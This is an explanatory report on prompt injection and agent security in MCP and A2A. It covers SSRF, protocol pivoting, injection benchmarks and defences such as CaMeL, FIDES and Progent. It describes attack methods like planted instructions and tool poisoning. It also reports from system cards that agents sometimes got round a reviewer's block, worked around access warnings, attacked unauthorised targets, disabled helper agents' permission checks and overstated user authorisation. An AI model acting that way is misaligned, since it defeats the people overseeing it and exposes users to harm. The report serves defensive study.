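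That is a plausible reason an experienced developer might guard a public web form but not an MCP tool. However, the draft weakens its case by wrongly stating that MCP defines no normative security requirements. MCP has several, including the rule that servers MUST validate all tool inputs. The draft's automated scanner had found the flaw only in servers built for testing, and the draft left trials on live servers to future work.

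The draft also describes *protocol pivoting*, in which an attack begins in one protocol and continues in another. A planted instruction leads an agent to misuse an MCP tool. The agent then delegates a task through A2A, and the next agent trusts the task as much as it trusts the sender. *Protocol Pivoting*, a preprint published in May 2026, calls this a new class of attack and argues that designers secured each protocol on the assumption that it would operate alone.

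Critics see these as familiar problems under a new name. *The scary part isn't "new AI," it's old trust mistakes* (claudenews, 2026), an anonymous commentary on Ars Technica's coverage, reports that the security specialists quoted in that coverage partly disagreed with Mohiuddin over whether this is a new class of problem. The commentator leans towards calling it prompt injection and describes Google's flaw as careless handling of web requests. The commentary carries little authority by itself, but the details of Google's fix support its description of that flaw.

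Much of the disagreement disappears when the claim that SSRF is widespread is separated from the claim that attackers can pivot from MCP to A2A. As Stanciuc describes them, all five fixes concern what a single server fetches, and none of the flaws they addressed required an attacker to move between the two protocols. The fixes are evidence that SSRF is widespread, but they don't show how often pivoting would succeed in practice.

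Judged by whether the standard requires, permits or forbids the unsafe behaviour, SSRF is mainly a fault of the implementations. MCP does not require a server to fetch whatever address it receives. JPMorgan had adapted its server from an Amazon Web Services project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller. A server that fetches such addresses without checking them breaks the rule on validating inputs, but that rule is broad and does not mention addresses or redirects.

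Flaws in the login process are more closely tied to the MCP standard itself. A client that needs to log in may have to fetch information from an address the server supplies. *MCP Security Research* reports that the official Python and TypeScript SDKs fetched such an address without checking its origin, which affected Claude Desktop and Claude Code. Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate. In MCP's preferred way of registering clients, the authorization server likewise fetches an address that the client supplies.

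Even here the standard does not require an unsafe fetch, because a program can check the address first. CraftedSignal describes a library, listed under CVE-2026-45609, that left out the SSRF defences MCP outlines for this case. But when a standard makes it routine for programs to fetch addresses supplied by strangers, every implementer has to get those defences right.

The standards permit pivoting. An A2A agent can authenticate the orchestrator, apply a policy of trusting everything it sends, and still conform to the protocol.

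The structural and ordinary readings of the SSRF cases predict different things, though not the thing Mohiuddin tested.

| Observation | If the cause is structural | If these are ordinary mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated teams make the same error | Expected | Expected |
| The flaw's frequency in MCP servers, compared with other web software that fetches addresses | Clearly higher | About the same |
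| Developers guard their web forms but not their MCP tools | Common | Uncommon |
| New servers written after the publicity | Still have the flaw until the standard or its libraries change | Have it less often as developers apply known checks |

SSRF was common in web software long before MCP, so unrelated teams would probably produce it whatever the protocol's design. Mohiuddin was also looking for this flaw, and one cannot tell from his five successes how many servers he examined without finding it. The JPMorgan case fits ordinary developer error slightly better than a protocol flaw, since its developers had protected one tool and missed the one next to it.

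*Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools* (Divya, 2026) reports 253 verified vulnerabilities across 118 MCP servers, or about two per server. That rate suggests careless programming is widespread, but the count does not include a comparison with similar software outside MCP. Until someone makes that comparison, the fixes are stronger evidence for better address checks than for a redesign of the protocol. The case for changing how agents delegate work is that requests passed between agents lack information about who asked, which no address check can supply.

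### What a chain of delegation would have to carry

For the last server to check the engineer's permission, that permission has to reach it in a form that the agents in between cannot alter. AGNTCY sketches a credential for this purpose. With simpler names, and without its signature, one for the payment service might look like this:

```json
{"iss": "https://identity.example.com",
 "sub": "engineer@example.com",
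 "act": {"sub": "specialist",
         "act": {"sub": "orchestrator"}},
 "a2a": {"taskId": "task-52"},
 "authorization_details": [{
   "actions": ["restart"],
   "locations": ["https://mcp.example.com/infra"],
   "datatypes": ["service:payments-api"]}],
 "cnf": {"jkt": "fingerprint-of-specialist-key"},
 "exp": 1786459927}
```

Ordinary tokens often include their issuer and expiry time too, but one for the specialist would usually lack the list of agents, the task and the exact action permitted.

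| What the last server needs to know | Field |
|---|---|
| Who issued the credential | `iss` |
| On whose behalf the agents are acting | `sub` |
| Which agents took part | `act`, with one agent nested inside the other |
| Which task the permission belongs to | `taskId` |
| What the agent may do, where, and to which service | `authorization_details` |
| Whether the caller is the agent that received the permission | `cnf`, a fingerprint of the agent's key |
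| Whether the permission has expired | `exp` |

The server would refuse a request to delete the payment service, or to restart a different one, because neither matches the permitted action. It would also have to check its own rules on whether the engineer may restart this service, because a valid credential proves that the engineer agreed to the restart but not that they had the authority to allow it.

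If an agent hands the work on again, the permission should only become narrower:

permissions after the handover ⊆ permissions before the handover.

Without this rule, an agent in the middle could turn permission to restart one service into permission to restart them all.

Most of this is still a proposal. AGNTCY's current system can identify an agent and let an administrator decide which tools it may call, with human approval where needed. The agent's permission does not end when the task does. The project has not yet settled the format of the task credential, or how an approval in its own system would resume a paused A2A task.

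A2A messages also lack a standard field for the requested operation. An MCP call names its tool, so a server can check the name against a policy. An A2A agent has to work out what the sender wants from free text, which ordinary code cannot do reliably. AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the sender declares the intended action and the affected service. The receiver would refuse any work beyond what was declared, but it could not treat the declaration as proof of permission, because any agent could then gain authority by claiming it.

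The engineer's original goal is harder to enforce. "Fix it if that is safe" can help a person decide whether to approve a restart, but a server cannot check a call against it. In the example, the approval request would show the engineer the goal and the proposed restart, but not that the idea came from a customer's complaint. Restarting the payment service is a plausible fix for a slow checkout. If the engineer approved it, every name, signature and permission in the chain would be correct even though the attacker had chosen the action. To prevent that, the orchestrator would also have to pass on the source of the text behind its request.

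## How far a model's own judgement protects the user

In the payment-service example, only the orchestrator's model had received both the engineer's request and the customer's complaint. The only remaining protection was for that model to recognise the planted instruction and ignore it.

### What a model can do that a rule cannot

A rule covers only the cases its author foresaw. If a host blocks all outgoing mail after an agent has read private code, it also blocks an email booking a restaurant, although a model can see that the email contains no code. A model can also recognise that a vague request such as "tidy up my inbox" doesn't include sending a payslip to a stranger. It can use this judgement with any server, without a change to MCP.

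Newer models are much better at protecting the user. OpenAI's *system card* for GPT-6 Astra, a report on how the model was tested, was published in September 2026. One test put models in simulated workplaces with email, messaging and sales software, and gave them ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Every task had a safe solution. The older GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment, in 18.8% of cases, while Astra did so in 3.4%.

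Anthropic's models have improved too. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 scenarios where it controlled a web browser. If attacks on a leading model almost never work, a company might reasonably decide that elaborate rules do its users more harm than good.

### Ranking instructions by source

Developers improve resistance partly by training models to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, which ranks instructions by source. The operator's instructions come above the user's, and text returned by a tool has no authority of its own. The host marks each piece of text with a role, such as "system", "user" or "tool". In training, the developer gives the model conflicting instructions from these sources and rewards it for following the higher-ranked one.

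OpenAI generates many of these conflicts with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find successful attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI distinguishes direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, from indirect attacks, which arrive in material such as emails, web pages or tool results.

The model's ranking of instructions by role is learned behaviour. The model has no equivalent of the check an operating system makes when a program tries to open a protected file. The operating system compares the program's rights with the file's permissions, and nothing written in the file can change the result. Role markers are part of the model's input, and training only makes the model more likely to respect them, so unfamiliar wording can still lead it to ignore them.

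The ranking also depends on the host marking text correctly. An A2A message from another agent arrives under `ROLE_USER`, so a host that keeps this role when passing the message to the model will rank an instruction planted by a customer as highly as a user's request. A tool description is harder to rank, because the model is supposed to follow its advice on how to use the tool.

Sometimes the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a tool result. If a programmer asks an agent to follow a project's set-up guide, the agent should act on the guide's instructions, but only those that concern the set-up. The model has to judge where that permission ends, which may be why indirect attacks work more often than direct ones. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks, compared with 99.99% of direct attacks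 in OpenAI's tests, so indirect attacks succeeded nearly 300 times as often.

### What the current tests measure

OpenAI tests indirect attacks with GPT-Red and reports the average share that succeed. The security company Gray Swan runs a separate test with attacks collected in public competitions. For Astra, it used 1,810 of these attacks, covering coding, tool use and computer use, and estimated how often at least one of 15 attempts in a scenario would succeed. The Decoder gives the results Anthropic published in July for its own models.

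| Model | OpenAI's test, average success of an attack | Gray Swan's test, success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 2.0% |

Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on the external benchmark. The figures for the two companies' models are only roughly comparable, because the attacks and the safeguards active during the test may differ. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates of up to 92% in an older Gray Swan test for models such as GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which belongs to an earlier generation.

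Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, the failure rate fell about eighteenfold on OpenAI's own test but only about threefold on Gray Swan's. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, so its own test probably contains more attacks similar to those used in training. Gray Swan's test is the better guide to how Astra would perform against new attackers.

The perfect browser result rules out a high success rate for attacks like these, but not a rate of 1% or 2%. If the true rate were 2.3% and an attacker tried once in each of 129 unrelated scenarios, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance that every attempt failed.

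Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural audit of Mythos 5.2, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5. These were not injection tests, and Anthropic said little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse. But if it makes models more careful, published rates will look better than those in everyday use.

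Since these results, Anthropic has released its 5.2 models (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 9 November 2026) and OpenAI has published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026).

### A low rate over many attempts

An attacker who can plant text can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

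1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Here is the result for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol, using their average rates on OpenAI's indirect test.

| Attempts | GPT-6 Astra, *p* = 0.21% | GPT-6 Sol, *p* = 2.87% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 2.9% |
| 15 | 3.1% | 35.4% |
| 100 | 19.0% | 94.6% |
| 1,000 | 87.8% | Almost 100% |

Repeated attacks are not independent, because a failed attempt is evidence about whether the next will succeed. In Gray Swan's test, 4.7% of single attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, but The Decoder reports 33.6% and 63%.

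These numbers are close to what we would see if 37% of the scenarios were completely safe from these attacks and each attempt in the other 63% had a 7.5% chance of working. The average chance of at least one success would then be 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred. The real pattern is surely less tidy, but repetition apparently helps an attacker a great deal in some scenarios and hardly at all in others. The average therefore understates the risk for a user whose normal work resembles one of the vulnerable scenarios.

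The formula can also underestimate the risk, because an attacker may learn from failed attempts. Many defences that looked strong against fixed attacks have failed when researchers let attackers adapt to them.

Readers therefore need to know what a published percentage measures. Digital Applied (2026) reports a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on Fable 5 as a coding agent, with 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The company's summary does not make clear whether 0.41% is the rate for a single attempt or the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded. If it is the rate for a single attempt, the formula gives a 56% chance of at least one success in 200. If it is the share of scenarios, Fable 5 is far safer than that.

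If 10,000 agents read the same planted web page and each has a 0.21% chance of obeying it, the expected number of successful attacks is 21, even if the agents' responses are not independent. The successes might cluster, with none on most pages and hundreds on a few, but the average is still 21 per page. The 0.21% rate comes from OpenAI's test environments, and TechRepublic points out that such figures do not measure the probability of a breach in practice.

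A model with a leading test score can still be attacked successfully in a finished product. Opus 4.5 did better than its rivals in Gray Swan's test, yet VentureBeat reports that the security company PromptArmor used an injection to make it leak private data from Cowork, an Anthropic agent. The model's judgement failed, and the sandbox's overly broad list of permitted addresses let the data out through Anthropic's own API. Willison said it was unfair to expect ordinary users to watch for signs of an injection.

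### Does MCP make a model easier to attack?

Most tests compare models with each other, but in *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) tried to isolate the effect of MCP. They ran 847 attack scenarios on three older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. The models reached their tools through MCP servers in one condition and called equivalent functions directly in the other. The tools, attack texts, prompting strategy and delays were the same in both.

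| Kind of attack | Direct calls | MCP | MCP with the proposed extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in retrieved content | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool results | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Spread from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Sampling requests | Not possible | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

Maloyan and Namiot summarise the difference between the first two conditions as an increase of "23–41%". These figures are percentage points, and the range leaves out the smallest increase, 16.6 points for instructions in retrieved content. They conclude that MCP's architecture makes attacks more successful and that hardening individual servers cannot solve the problem.

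The experiment does not show how MCP would have this effect. A model receives only the text that the host puts in its context window, not the protocol's messages. If that text had been identical in both conditions, the success rates should have been about the same. The text or its arrangement must therefore have differed, and MCP leaves that arrangement to the host. An application that calls tools directly can also mix text from several sources. The doubling may be real for the software that Maloyan and Namiot built, but it is weak evidence about MCP clients in general.

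They also misread the standard. They analyse "v1.0, December 2024", but MCP revisions are identified by date, and the only one from 2024 appeared in November. They show a server declaring support for sampling and argue that a server could use sampling without having declared it. In MCP, the client declares sampling support, because the client provides the model. A server that sends a sampling request to a client without that support gains no new power, since the client can refuse. The highest success rate in the table applies to sampling, which few clients ever supported and the maintainers have now deprecated.

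Their criticism of missing provenance is sounder, since MCP still has no standard field for it.

### What AttestMCP adds

Under the proposed extension, AttestMCP, an authority signs a certificate that lists what a server may do, and each message carries a code that proves which server sent it. Sampling requests carry a label with their origin. Data may move from one server to another only with the user's permission. The extension adds a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per message, which is too short to notice next to the time a model takes to answer.

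The restriction on moving data seems to do much of the work, and Maloyan and Namiot measured what it costs.

| Movement of data between servers | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| The user decides each time | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Forbidden | 8.7% | 61.8% |

AttestMCP normally asks the user for approval, but its reported 8.7% for attacks between servers matches the figure for a complete ban. A company that wants this level of protection should probably expect its agents to complete 62% of their tasks rather than 87%. The results also assume that users read each question carefully, which few of the testers in Anthropic's study of approval prompts did.

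If the four kinds of attack cover all the scenarios, any weighting of them that gives the overall figure of 52.8% without the extension gives at least 13.8% with it, not the reported 12.4%. The gap is small, but it is another reason not to rely on the exact reduction. It is also unclear why certificates would protect a model against instructions in retrieved content, because a signed message from an honest server can still contain text written by a stranger. Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that their extension cannot solve this.

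A smaller experiment in the same study is a better test of how much a model's obedience protects the user. Maloyan and Namiot told the models never to pass data between servers without the user's explicit confirmation. Attacks between servers still succeeded 47.2% of the time, down from 61.3%. Current models would probably follow the instruction more reliably, but a ban enforced in code does not depend on the model's compliance.

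### Attacks that a model has no chance to refuse

*MCPSECBENCH* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 kinds of attack on Claude Desktop with Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Cursor, with 15 runs of each. Claude Desktop resisted every ordinary prompt injection, but tool poisoning succeeded every time. How well a model recognises hostile instructions can thus depend heavily on where they appear, as the low refusal rates in MCPTox also suggested.

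Two attacks on the connection between client and server, DNS rebinding and altering messages in transit, worked in every run on all three products. The model cannot refuse them because they take place in software it does not control. Yang and colleagues attribute both to a gap in the MCP specification. This is overstated for DNS rebinding, since the specification already requires servers to check the Origin header.

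The two add-on defences tested stopped, on average, 17.9% and 28.9% of the attacks they were meant to cover. The sample is small, with one design for each attack. A model that resists all 15 attempts could still have a true failure rate of up to about 18%.

### Overstepping without an attacker

Agents also exceed their permissions when nobody is trying to mislead them, usually because a restriction stops them from finishing a task. OpenAI tested this in several ways for Astra's system card.

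In one test, a second model blocked a command as unsafe and told the agent not to try anything similar. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the decision in 5% of runs. It mostly repeated a similar command, but in 0.3% of runs it exploited a badly configured reviewer. Astra never did either. In another test, the agent met a warning in its working environment, such as an "access denied" message. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI notes that most of these cases were low-stakes and that it had switched off outside safeguards, many of which would probably have stopped the agent.

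The third test gave models extremely hard hacking exercises and placed an easier target, which they had no permission to attack, in the surrounding test system. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI warns that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every limit in other settings.

Anthropic's models have similar failings. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on their system card, reports that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety filters or broken permission checks to finish a task, and sometimes overstated what the user had authorised. In fewer than 0.01% of cases, it started helper agents with their permission checks turned off. The commentary also reports that the model tended to accept claims of authorisation it could not verify.

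Written instructions reduce such behaviour, but not evenly. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, a policy telling the model when to ask for confirmation cut unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the overall rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Unauthorised transactions became less common, but data leaks barely changed, at 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it.

These failures make enforcement a matter of both security and alignment (whether a model's behaviour matches what people intend). A server that requires permission to delete a file will block an unauthorised deletion whether an attacker prompted it or the model attempted it on its own to finish a task. In either case, an instruction in the context window protects the file only if the model follows it.

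The two problems still need somewhat different rules. The rule from the issue-tracker example applies only when an outsider's text is in the context window, so it would not stop an agent that decided on its own to publish private code. Limits on which tools the agent may call, which accounts it may use and who may receive its messages apply whether or not an attacker is involved.

If a model overstates its permission, its claims also cannot serve as evidence of that permission. The host needs its own record of what the user approved, and a server should not accept a confirmation that the model can fill in. These checks have to run where the agent cannot change their code, since some agents have looked for gaps in the checks.

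OpenAI does not rely on Astra's judgement alone. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published in November 2026, lists model alignment as one layer of protection, alongside sandboxes, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. In a tool call, the model's judgement is most useful for choices that a rule would handle badly, such as which of two plausible recipients the user meant. A limit that must hold every time, such as a ban on sending customer records outside the company, must be enforced by code that does not depend on the model's judgement.

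## Enforcing rules outside the model by tracking data

Code can enforce a ban on sending customer records outside the company only if every tool call passes through it on the way from the model to the client that sends the request. The code checks each proposed call against a *policy*, a set of rules for allowing or refusing calls, using labels that show where the data came from and who may read it. It ignores the model's reasons for the call, because planted text can shape those too.

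This method, *information-flow control*, comes from 1970s research on ordinary programs that handle secrets. It is harder to apply to agents because a model mixes everything it reads, and nobody can say exactly which text influenced its answer.

### The label rule and a policy for mail

In Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, the host labels each piece of data the agent receives, passes the labels on to anything derived from it, and checks the labels before each tool call.

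An output is at most as trusted, and at least as confidential, as its inputs. If the confidentiality label is a list of people who may read the data, then

readers of output = readers of input 1 ∩ readers of input 2 ∩ … ∩ readers of input *n*.

In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. One is from Priya and previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet. Once the agent has read both, only people allowed to read both emails may read what it writes. That leaves {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the host will not send it to Marco automatically. Here the rule prevents an accidental leak, with no attacker involved.

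Microsoft also publishes a sample policy for posting to a chat channel. Adapted to mail, it looks like this:

```text
if the context is trusted:                      allow
else if every recipient may read the message:   allow
else:                                           ask the user
```

The first line lets users share confidential material deliberately. An attacker cannot exploit it, because the attacker's text makes the context untrusted. The second line allows messages that reveal nothing new to their recipients. In the issue-tracker example, the stranger's issue makes the context untrusted and the outside address is not among the code's permitted readers, so the host asks the developer to approve the call. A company that expects people to approve such requests out of habit could have the host refuse the call instead.

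This policy has two gaps. In a trusted context, it doesn't stop the model from leaking data by mistake. It also lets a planted instruction make the agent send a misleading message to a colleague who is allowed to read it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter policy, which allows a message only if the context is trusted *and* every recipient is allowed to read it. That closes both gaps, but an agent that had read any outside text could no longer send mail.

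### CaMeL writes the plan before reading anything

Researchers at Google DeepMind presented CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on a 2023 idea by Simon Willison called the dual LLM pattern, which uses one model to plan and another to read untrusted text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how the newer system works:

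1. A planning model receives the user's request but no tool results. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, such as an address, the interpreter passes that text to a second, *quarantined* model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
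4. The interpreter records the sources and permitted readers of every value, and of every value derived from it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the arguments and their labels.

If the developer only wants a summary of the new issues, the program fetches them, has the quarantined model summarize them, and displays the result. The stranger's instruction to email the private code reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot send anything. The program contains no call to an email tool, and the instruction cannot add one. This protection comes from the order of the steps and applies before any policy checks a label.

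Labels matter when the task itself involves mail. Suppose the developer asks the agent to explain the bug in issue 12 using the private code, and to send the explanation to the engineer named in the issue. The program might be:

```python
issue = get_issue(12)
code = read_private_file("export.py")
text = query_quarantined_llm("Explain this bug", [issue, code])
address = query_quarantined_llm("Find the engineer's address", issue)
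send_email(recipient=address, body=text)
```

The stranger has put an outside address in the issue. Every step is one the developer asked for, and only a value is wrong.

| Value | Sources | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `issue` | The stranger | Anyone |
| `code` | The company | Staff |
| `text` | The stranger and the company | Staff |
| `address` | The stranger | Anyone |

At the last line, the interpreter applies the policy and either blocks the message or asks the developer, because the recipient's address came from the stranger and the recipient is not on the staff. The dual LLM pattern alone would have sent the message, because it keeps the planning model away from untrusted text but does not track the values extracted from that text. If the address belonged to a known colleague, the interpreter could send the message without asking the developer.

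### FIDES keeps the usual loop and hides what would taint it

In Microsoft's FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System), the model chooses each call after receiving the result of the previous one, as most agents do, so it doesn't need a complete program in advance. The host keeps a label for the whole context window. If a result contains data that would make the context less trusted, FIDES stores that data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. For example, the model might see an issue's number and date but not its text.

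The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. It can also open the variable, but this makes the context untrusted and may rule out later tool calls. A third option is to have a quarantined model answer a question about the variable. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a calendar entry if any recent email requests a meeting. The quarantined model answers only yes or no, so an attacker who controls the email can influence the plan by only one bit, which a policy can allow. A second query extracts the date and participants into another variable, which the model passes unopened to the calendar tool.

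The guarantee covers data that moves directly from one place to another, but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of calls. If an agent sends a reminder only when an account is overdrawn, the reminder reveals that the account is overdrawn even if it contains no figures. Costa and colleagues chose this limit because blocking such inferences would prevent the agent from taking almost any visible action after it had read anything confidential.

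### Progent limits the tools for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules about tools and their arguments instead of labels on data. For the task of summarizing issues, a policy might allow only `list_issues` on one repository. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, so an attempt to send mail would fail whatever the model has read.

Writing such a policy by hand for every request would be impractical, so a language model drafts it from the user's task and proposes changes as results arrive. An attacker's text could influence those proposals. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that can prove whether one set of rules permits anything another does not. It applies a change automatically only if

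calls allowed after the change ⊆ calls allowed before it.

Any other change needs approval. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy lets the agent find only that email. The list requires summarizing other emails and posting to Slack, so someone must approve a broader policy. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox. Even if the drafting model follows it, letting the agent send mail would expand the policy again, and the approver can refuse. Only 6% of policy changes in the researchers' tests were expansions.

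Because Progent does not track where an argument came from, it can miss a leak through a permitted tool. In the same example, the final rule fixes the recipient of the Slack message but allows any text. CaMeL would also check whether that recipient may read the text. But Progent does not need servers to supply labels, and a developer can add it to an existing agent as a check between the agent and its tools.

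### Six patterns for narrower agents

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They propose agents that can do less, on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

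| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Very little, but the agent cannot react to what it finds |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes the list of calls before reading outside data | Change the contents of a message the plan includes |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as whether it is an invoice | Pass off a false document as an invoice |
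| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads outside text, and the planning model handles its answers only by name | Supply a false value, such as a wrong address |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a full program first, as in CaMeL | Change the contents of a message, unless a policy also checks the data |
| Context minimization | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Plant instructions in data that stays in the context |

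The last pattern suits a car dealer's chatbot, for instance. A customer's request might include an instruction to offer a large discount. The chatbot turns the request into a database query, deletes the request, and writes its answer from the results alone.

These patterns fit some products much better than others. A customer-service bot with three permitted actions loses little from the action-selector pattern. A software engineering agent has to read unfamiliar code and documentation and then act on them. Of the six patterns, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply only the dual LLM pattern to such an agent.

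### What the protection costs

Most of these systems report results on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. It contains 97 ordinary tasks and plants attacks in the data that tools return. Code checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's task.

| System, test and model | Successful attacks without it | Successful attacks with it | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
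|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, all four environments, GPT-4o | 152 | 0 | 84% | 50% |
| Progent, all four environments, GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% | 79.4% | 76.3% |
| CaMeL's policies, banking only, GPT-5.2 | 1 in 240 runs | 0 in 231 | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| CaMeL's policies, banking only, MiMo-v2.5 | 4 in 382 runs | 0 in 357 | 70.8% | 37.5% |

The completion rates for FIDES are simple averages across the four environments, measured without attacks. The rates for Progent come from *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), which also reports that Progent raised completion under attack from 54.0% to 61.3%. This may be because an agent that cannot follow the attacker's instruction goes on to finish the user's task.

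The CaMeL figures come from *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), which tested the system with its policies off and on. Even with the policies off, CaMeL has a defence, because it keeps its planning model away from untrusted text. That separation alone stopped more than 99% of the attacks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool or file that the user's task would never involve, so only the other 47 test the policies. A perfect score on 47 combinations is statistically compatible with a failure rate of about 8%, so the design of these systems is a better reason to trust them than the score.

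Some of the drop in task completion comes from the model. Hiding data in variables lowered FIDES's completion rate from 84% to 61% even without policies, partly because GPT-4o confused the variables' names. Adding the policies lowered it by another 11 points. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, completion in the travel environment rose from 41% to 68%. But CaMeL's stricter policies cut completion to 37.5% for both models that Garby and colleagues tried, so a better model is unlikely to complete the tasks those policies prevent.

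Estimates of how many tasks agents complete under CaMeL vary widely. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* cites a completion rate of 77% from CaMeL's developers. *SecureClaw* (2026), which used an adapted version of the released code, found that CaMeL completed only 29 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, although none of 629 attacks succeeded. In the same comparison, Progent completed 59 tasks but let through at least 20 attacks. The results evidently depend heavily on the choice of model and policy, so a company would need to measure the drop in completed tasks on its own work.

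A lower AgentDojo score can reflect refusals that a defense is designed to make. Several of the benchmark's banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and Costa and colleagues found that most of FIDES's failures were intended refusals of such tasks. CaMeL takes substantially longer to run, which *ToolFence* (2026) attributes to writing the program, rewriting it after errors, and making extra calls to the quarantined model.

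### Extensions and deployments in 2026

FIDES became an experimental feature of Microsoft's Agent Framework in May, according to the company's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). In the announcement's example, an agent that sorts bug reports reads a public issue and then a private file. The tool for posting comments accepts only public material, so the framework blocks the comment or asks the user.

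If a developer forgets to label a tool in Microsoft's Agent Framework, the framework treats the tool's output as trusted and public. A tool that fetches web pages could then bring in an attacker's text without triggering any restrictions on the agent. Microsoft has asked developers whether the framework should treat unlabelled tools as untrusted instead. That would be safer, but the framework would refuse more actions by existing agents until someone labelled their tools.

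GitHub's command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI, also has experimental support. It updates a context label after each tool result and enforces policies for some tools on GitHub's own MCP server, but not yet for other servers. In the issue-tracker example, the mail server would need something else, such as the open-source gateway Microsoft has published to add labels and policies to existing servers. The two companies' labels don't yet match entirely. Microsoft's post describes issues in private repositories as trusted, while the code documented on pkg.go.dev marks every issue as untrusted. After an agent reads an issue in a private repository, a policy that requires a trusted context would therefore allow an action under the first scheme and block it under the second.

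Researchers have mostly extended CaMeL and FIDES rather than replaced them. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks CaMeL's program before the program makes any call. Suppose a security team requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached that step, perhaps after a long investigation. CaMeLoT examines every path through the program, finds the one without approval, and returns it to the planning model for repair. It simplifies loops to make this possible, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

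*APPA* (2026) helps a blocked agent find a permitted way to continue, so the agent completes more tasks without the block being weakened. Removing one part of this recovery process lowered task completion to 35.0%, and removing another lowered it to 56.5%. No attacks succeeded in either case.

Other projects apply label tracking in new settings. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, *SPA* (2026) covers agents that keep information between requests, and *Flowsh* (2026) covers command shells. For groups of agents, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) compares a joint version of CaMeL with one that protects each agent separately.

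### Who writes the policies

CaMeL's developers acknowledge that users have to specify and maintain security policies. This worries Willison, who has struggled with the access rules of cloud services despite two decades of work on application security. To add a server to Microsoft's gateway, a developer has to define each tool's output format, write a function that passes on its labels, and write or choose a policy.

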